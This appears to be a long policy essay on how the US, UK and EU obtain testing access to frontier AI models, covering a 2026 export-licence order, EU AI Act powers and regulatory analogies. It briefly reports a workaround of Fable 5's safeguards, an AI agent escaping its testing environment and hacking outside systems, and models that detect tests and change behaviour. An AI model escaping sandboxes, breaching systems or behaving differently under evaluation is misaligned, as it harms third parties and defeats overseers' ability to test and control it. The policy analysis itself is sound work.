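The 30 days come before even a limited release, so officials could see a model earlier than they would under a rule about public launches. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered three days would still meet the terms. The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

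Keeping benchmarks secret prevents developers from training their models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director would both help set the standard and judge whether a model met it. It proposed using federally funded research centres as outside assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

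The order also moved influence away from CAISI, which held the testing agreements. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to lead the work, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, only had to be consulted, through the director of NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also predicted that participating companies would face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. That would be a real advance, because companies have told governments least about training.

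A White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still voluntary, and two months later the Federation of American Scientists described the assessment and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes and found no public criteria for becoming a partner.

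### Three letters about Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, his commerce secretary imposed a licence requirement on two models. The main events took three weeks:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.
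- **12 June:** Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied inside the United States too, and to Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.
- **26 June:** A second letter let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again.
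- **30 June:** A third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the first letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. HSF Kramer put the time allowed for compliance at 90 minutes.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic and the administration give very different accounts of how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It adds that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. The administration accused the company of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump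 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

CAISI was the obvious body to settle this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and that CAISI made such assessments for the Commerce Department. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations a few days after the June order. The public therefore has only the government's and Anthropic's accounts of what CAISI concluded.

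American officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Lutnick was overruling Anthropic's decision to sell a model that his government had already examined, not seeking access to it. He was using a power to delay or block a release that no American official clearly had in 2023.

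### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used the same kind of private letter that BIS used in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented, because the department had never treated a model, or access to one, as something it could control in this way.

The export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to call that a release. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access. The letter also restricted foreigners from everywhere, although one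 rule it cited was about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

The department could answer that access to a model leaks its technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

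Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Anthropic chose to negotiate. By complying, it got its models back in 18 days, probably much sooner than a court would have issued a final ruling. A government can therefore get results from a power that a court might reject, as long as the company loses more by waiting than by complying.

The order's effect also went beyond its legal basis. Export controls don't normally stop an American company from selling to Americans, but this order did because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from the rest. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can identify its foreign users next time, a similar order would cut off only them.

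### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's science and technology office and its national cyber director's office asked OpenAI to stagger the release. On 26 June the company opened the model to a small group of partners, which it had told staff would number about 20. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

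OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, which was true in the narrow sense that no letter had ordered it to do anything. But it had just watched a competitor lose its best products overnight. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending networks. It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a full release.

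The limits ended in early July. A White House official then denied that the government had cleared the model, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval. It also fits poorly with Lutnick's statement a week earlier that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

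Kessler was more direct when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next company come forward. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). The framework's text rules out compulsory licensing, but companies that stayed out now faced a possible penalty.

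### The value of a threat

In the simple bargaining model, cooperation is worth 12 and the two sides split the gain from a deal equally. If the government's fallback is 0 and the company's is 6, the government gets 3. A credible threat to take a product off the market makes the company's fallback worse. If it drops to 2, the gain from a deal is 12 − 0 − 2 = 10, so the government gets 5 and the company gets 2 + 5 = 7. The government does better even though it has gained no legal right to test anything.

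But carrying out the threat also hurts the government. The shutdown took Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own systems, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it had set back American allies' cyber defences. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that more than 100 security researchers objected publicly. If a breakdown leaves the government 2 worse off, its fallback is −2. The gain from a deal becomes 12 + 2 − 2 = 12, and the government ends up with −2 + 6 = 4.

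The threat may also make cooperation less valuable if companies become more guarded about what they tell officials. If the threat reduced the total from 12 to 10, the gain would be 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 and the government would get −2 + 5 = 3, the same as before the threat. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government can win a confrontation and still be no better off.

Companies have a new reason to be guarded. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Anthropic's product, the government heard about it, and the product was offline within days of its launch. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model might now hesitate to tell an official. Nobody has shown that a company has held back a finding for this reason, and Anthropic promised after the shutdown to report such weaknesses faster. But if a company did hold one back, officials would have difficulty detecting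 it.

### Britain at the back of the queue

The Office of the National Cyber Director also made the September request that kept Mythos 5.1 away from Britain's institute. As with GPT-5.6, officials are not known to have issued an order.

The official reason, securing American systems first, makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, since each additional tester increases the risk that those flaws will leak. But Britain's institute was among the groups that attacked Fable's safeguards before the June launch, and it is much better funded than the American centre. By keeping it out, the White House gave up a skilled second opinion on products that Americans would also use.

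The request doesn't seem to have given American testers anything they didn't already have, since they could have tested the models at the same time as the British. It changed the order in which governments saw a model, and put a close ally that had spent three years building its own access at a disadvantage.

The Straits Times described the administration's October reversal as part of a softer line on international safety work. It also reported that Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the administration enforces this requirement, officials will learn about failures after release, which early testing can miss.

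Britain got its access back, but it now knows that an American official can take it away with a phone call or an email. The June order had already shown other allies that a product they relied on could become unavailable in an afternoon. Both episodes give foreign governments a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere, though most alternatives to American models are Chinese.

### Testers who report to the White House

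The American testing centre lost some of its independence in the same months. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

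In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff of the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the AP article, carried by ABC News, worried that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which would help it.

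Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to stagger its release, and Cairncross's office also made the request about Britain. The people negotiating with the companies would therefore supervise the people testing the companies' products. One argument for this arrangement is that other agencies did not review Lutnick's June letter, and a single chain of command might have caught its problems earlier. But a negotiator who has promised a company a quick launch would rather not receive a bad test result, and a negotiator who wants a concession may be tempted to exaggerate a minor problem. Nobody has publicly shown that either has happened.

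If it did happen, outsiders would struggle to notice, because the centre has stopped publishing. Members of Congress began asking about this in August. Pressure on the companies is not the only reason for the secrecy. The Center for AI Safety described reports that officials wanted the traditional security agencies to take charge of AI's security risks, and those agencies rarely publish their work. But secrecy makes the pressure harder to justify, because when a government closes down a product used by hundreds of millions of people, its users have good reason to want to see the test results.

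The administration was also relying more on the companies in some respects. In September, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his officials had not said how they would monitor it.

### Whether officials saw more

The best evidence that pressure brought deeper access is the list of promises Anthropic made on the day it got its models back. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised designated agencies:

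- "expanded early access" to the models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside government testers
- prompt notice of serious ways around the safeguards, and its reports on malicious users before it published them
- teams to work on the government's research priorities, and a significant amount of computing power for government tests

Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had already given CAISI unprotected versions of its models and details of known weaknesses in 2025. Weights and training data are not on the list. Anthropic's computing power would let a small centre run more tests, but it would also make the centre depend on a company it is supposed to examine.

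The promises have more force than those of 2023. Baran reports that in his final letter, Lutnick cited commitments by Anthropic to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company failed to meet them. Officials had no comparable penalty for a company that ignored its commitments to the Biden White House. The penalty rests on a doubtful reading of export law, but Anthropic has already shown that it would rather comply than wait for a judge.

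OpenAI's case is weaker evidence that pressure gets more from companies. OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and officials had already seen what the model could do. The administration's request to limit the release changed the launch but, as far as is publicly known, not the depth of the tests.

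A threat works best when the government can see whether the company has complied. Anyone can check whether Fable 5 is on sale, but officials can't easily check whether a company has told them everything about how it trained a model or given them its most capable version. This makes it harder to punish a company for holding back, which probably explains why the United States gained so much more control over releases than knowledge of the models.

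Neither company argued afterwards that the government should stay out. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. Anthropic went further and asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to every frontier developer and include a power to block unsafe releases.

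## Would a legal right of access end the dependence?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order AI companies to open their models to its testers, and to fine them if they refuse. About five weeks later the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 through negotiation instead. Britain, which has no such power, had tested the first version of Mythos in April.

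A legal right of access to models would not give officials staff who know how to test them. Regulators of aircraft, banks and nuclear plants have had strong legal powers for decades, and some still came to rely on the companies they oversaw.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, and low enough that GPT-4 would have counted.

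The Commission's AI Office can go through three stages with a developer:

1. It can ask for information. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act makes developers keep, and anything else it needs to check that they are complying.
2. It can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the information was insufficient, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
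3. It can order changes. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Article 93 lets the office require a developer to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that withholds information or access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the 3 percent maximum would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but the official text has no separate ceiling for this. The maximum fine under the American Defense Production Act is $10,000.

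The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers request a model's weights, its source code and access to the machines that run it. They can also inspect and change the model's internal state as they use it, and they can have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests. In 2023 British officials had to give up on the weights and bargain for unlogged tests, but the Commission can now order both.

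Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. An amendment to the Act came into force six days before the Commission gained that power, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains, but left the dates for frontier models unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement started on time.

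### Whether the right covers unreleased models

Officials most want to see a model before its public release, and EU law may not give them that. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers say this exemption puts companies' internal testing out of the AI Office's reach. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also found legal experts questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

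The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks. A company can hardly do all of that after launch, so the Commission could argue that its power to check the work also starts before then. The July regulation also lets the Commission issue an urgent order keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, on first impression, that the company has broken the Act. No court is known to have ruled on where the exemption ends.

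Even on a broad reading, Article 92 does not provide for routine checks before each launch. Every request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline, and the office can make one only when documentation is incomplete or it is concerned about a systemic risk. UK AISI has no legal powers, but it has seen several models before release because companies agreed to show them. If Britain copied the EU's law exactly, it would gain a good way to investigate a suspect model but might still need companies' consent for testing before release.

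### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). UK AISI had about 100 employees around the same time, and it doesn't have to enforce a law. The AI Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics with other jobs. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

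Christoph thought in May that the office had too few staff for its duties and that few outside evaluators were qualified to test frontier models. He cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit would have to quadruple in size to reach that number, although other units do some of the supervision.

The office used its new powers within the first month. In late August, according to Borak (2026), the Commission sent more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests for information about safety, security and training. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it also asked about copyright. Such requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

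OpenAI and Anthropic then became the first test of the law's reach. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. Virkkunen said the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use.

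If a company gives an inadequate answer, the AI Office can ask again and threaten a fine, whereas UK AISI can only ask again. But both incidents happened during testing, so the office's first big case concerns the area where its powers are most disputed. By mid-October, it was not known to have fined anyone or used Article 92 to test a model.

The EU got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 through ENISA, its cybersecurity agency in Greece, and there is no public sign that the AI Office received the model. A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic's selected partners had received the model three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models.

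The Commission had no power to compel anyone for two of those three months, so it would be unfair to blame the law for the delay. Still, the episode suggests that the power made little immediate difference to a company that was already in talks. It may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the power existed.

A European legal right of access also doesn't bind the US government. If the AI Office had already had its powers in June and had demanded Mythos 5 while the Commerce Department's licence order was in force, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of the two. It would probably have obeyed the US government, which could shut down its business at home.

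### A right is worth more to someone who can test

In the simple bargaining model, a government with neither testers nor legal powers gets 3 of the 12, and one with skilled testers but no legal powers can get 4.

If a government has a legal right of access but no testers, the company must hand over its model to people who will learn little from it. The government's fallback rises only to 1, and the company's falls only from 6 to 5. The gain from a deal is 12 − 1 − 5 = 6, so the government gets 1 + 3 = 4. With both testers and a legal right, the fallbacks are 4 and 2, and the government gets 4 + 3 = 7. Either remedy alone adds one point to the government's payoff, and the two together add four.

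The combination is worth more because compulsion frightens a company mainly if the people who arrive are likely to find something.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the legal right of access that AI officials lack. No American airliner can carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, and the agency can demand any document or test before deciding. Yet it still lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

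When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in the unit that carried out checks for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

One of the new features was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The first version worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and could move the tail's control surface by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A Boeing pilot then got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that agreed to this did not know about the change. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors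 that two of its pilots had deceived that group.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on two flights, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA always had the right to ask about MCAS, but it didn't know there was something to ask, because the people who understood the software worked for Boeing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which the House transportation committee published, 39 percent of the employees who were supposed to act for the government reported undue pressure from the company.

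Legislation had made the dependence worse. In 2012 and again in 2018, Congress told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation, partly because manufacturers complained of delays. Congress tightened the rules only after the crashes, requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. A government that gains power over frontier models could also end up delegating testing to the companies if it can't hire enough testers and companies complain about delays.

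### Inspectors who stay on site

In banking and nuclear power, by contrast, government employees work inside the firm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require the owner to give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The EU's July regulation has a similar provision for AI models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones.

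Three features of these systems help with expertise as well as access:

- The regulated firms pay for most of it through compulsory fees, so the regulators depend much less on Congress's annual budget.
- The OCC has its own pay scale, above the ordinary federal one.
- Both agencies rotate their residents after some years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Fees would be a fairly good way to fund an American testing centre. The Institute for Progress estimated that a fully equipped one would cost $84 million a year, or about $17 million each if split equally among the five developers that had testing agreements with CAISI in May. Anthropic has already promised computing power for government tests, but that support is voluntary and Anthropic can stop providing it, whereas companies would have to pay a fee set by law.

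Resident examiners and inspectors still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of derivatives, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important figures out of its reports, and that examiners had failed to follow up on warnings in the reports they received. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years before workers found it in 2002. The NRC had resident inspectors there throughout, and had let the owner put off an inspection for several weeks.

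Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for yet another reason. The Federal Reserve's own review found that examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses, and that 31 supervisory findings were still open, about three times as many as at similar banks. The examiners had access and knew enough to be worried, but were slow to make the bank act.

AI testers would also face a problem that nuclear inspectors don't, according to Rost (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that disclosure can end secrecy about a simple system but not about a frontier model, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this. Rost rated six oversight systems without other raters and presents the resulting patterns as hypotheses, but the point about detection doesn't depend on the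 ratings.

Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen installed software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. American officials had the right to test the cars and did so for years, but a small team at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so the developer's own staff could be fooled too.

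### The proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major plans to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that day by the AI policy news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the existing testing centre in law.

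| Proposal | Access to models | Staff and money | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations | A new regulator | Could block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government evaluations | A new regulator | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A new regulator | Could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
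| H.R. 9363 (Jay Obernolte) | Legal status for the centre that does the testing | $20 million a year | None reported |

Schiff's bill would change the bargain most directly. At present a company can release a model even if talks with the government fail. If it needed approval, it could not sell the model until officials were satisfied, so failed talks would hurt it much more. The government would then have to test promptly and well. A regulator with too few testers would either delay harmless products or approve whatever the company recommended in its own report.

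The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the banking model, and it is the only one of the three that would put government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could see a model during development and hear about problems that nobody had thought to write down. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and companies now release new models every few months, so several generations would come out before then.

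H.R. 9363 addresses the other gap, the shortage of testers. Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to raise the sum, according to FedScoop. If Congress passed only this bill, the American centre would become more like UK AISI, with more staff but no legal right of access to the models. If Congress passed only one of the other bills and then underfunded the regulator, it would repeat the FAA's problem.

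### Private evaluators inside the companies

While Congress debated, companies began to let in private examiners. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like that of its employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

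OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Through these arrangements, outsiders could learn things that governments have struggled to find out. Someone who works alongside a company's engineers may hear how they trained a model and which internal tests went badly. Any government could also read a published METR report, including one that the White House had asked companies to keep waiting.

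The comparison with bank examiners fails in one important way, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator that loses its access also loses much of what makes its work valuable, so it has the same reason as UK AISI to preserve the relationship. Unlike UK AISI, it has no taxpayers or ministers to support it if the relationship deteriorates.

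The government's own staff would also learn little from reading someone else's report. Officials who relied on METR would depend on the companies to let it in, and on METR to notice what matters and be allowed to publish it. Six people inside one company are also far fewer than the OCC's 65 at JPMorgan. Relying on METR is still an improvement for a government with no testers, because an evaluator with a reputation for independence is a better source than the company. The benefit is smaller for Britain, which has its own testers.

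A government could keep more control by choosing the evaluators itself. The EU's July regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's independence, including any contracts with AI developers in the 12 months before a test. The rule is sensible, but it might count against the organisations that know frontier models best. To avoid this problem in the United States, the Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have agreements that restrict outside work, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

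Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and let private bodies do most of the overseeing. The government would authorise several of them, and developers that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball includes safeguards to stop overseers from competing for clients by being lenient. These would have to be strong, because a company that picks its own overseer would be tempted to pick a lenient one. The government would also need enough expertise to judge whether the private bodies were doing their work well.

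### Whether access should stay voluntary

Defenders of voluntary access have three main arguments, about speed, flexibility and candour.

Voluntary deals are quicker to make than laws. Britain had a promise of access within weeks of asking, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce it against frontier developers until August 2026. But legislators need to create a right of access only once, while officials have to renew a voluntary deal for each new model. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5 because it needed Anthropic's agreement, so the EU's experience does little to support voluntary access.

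On flexibility, Ball points out that several rules defined frontier models by the computing power used in training. Developers then started improving their models' reasoning with further training, and some models that were plainly at the frontier fell below the thresholds. Companies also update their models almost weekly, which makes it harder to say what counts as one model. These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of a statute, but weaker reasons to have no statute at all. Ball suggests regulating the company instead of the model, which a law could do. The EU's AI Act also leaves some detail to be decided later. It creates a right to request access, and the Commission decides in each case what kind it needs.

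Candour is the hardest thing for a legal right of access to secure. A company that fears punishment will have its lawyers review everything before sharing it, and an engineer who might have mentioned a strange test result informally will keep quiet. To encourage candour in American aviation, NASA has let pilots and controllers report their own mistakes confidentially since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The system has collected well over a million reports, many of them about mistakes that no inspector would have discovered.

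Yet that system works inside a heavily regulated industry. The FAA can offer to waive penalties only because it has the power to impose them, and pilots can't avoid an inspection by declining to report. AI regulators could likewise combine compulsory access to models with protection for companies that report a problem early.

A proper statute might worry companies less than the informal pressure they now face in the United States. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's letter. Under EU law, the European Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can impose a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel that fine.

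The Commission still describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet their duties. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.
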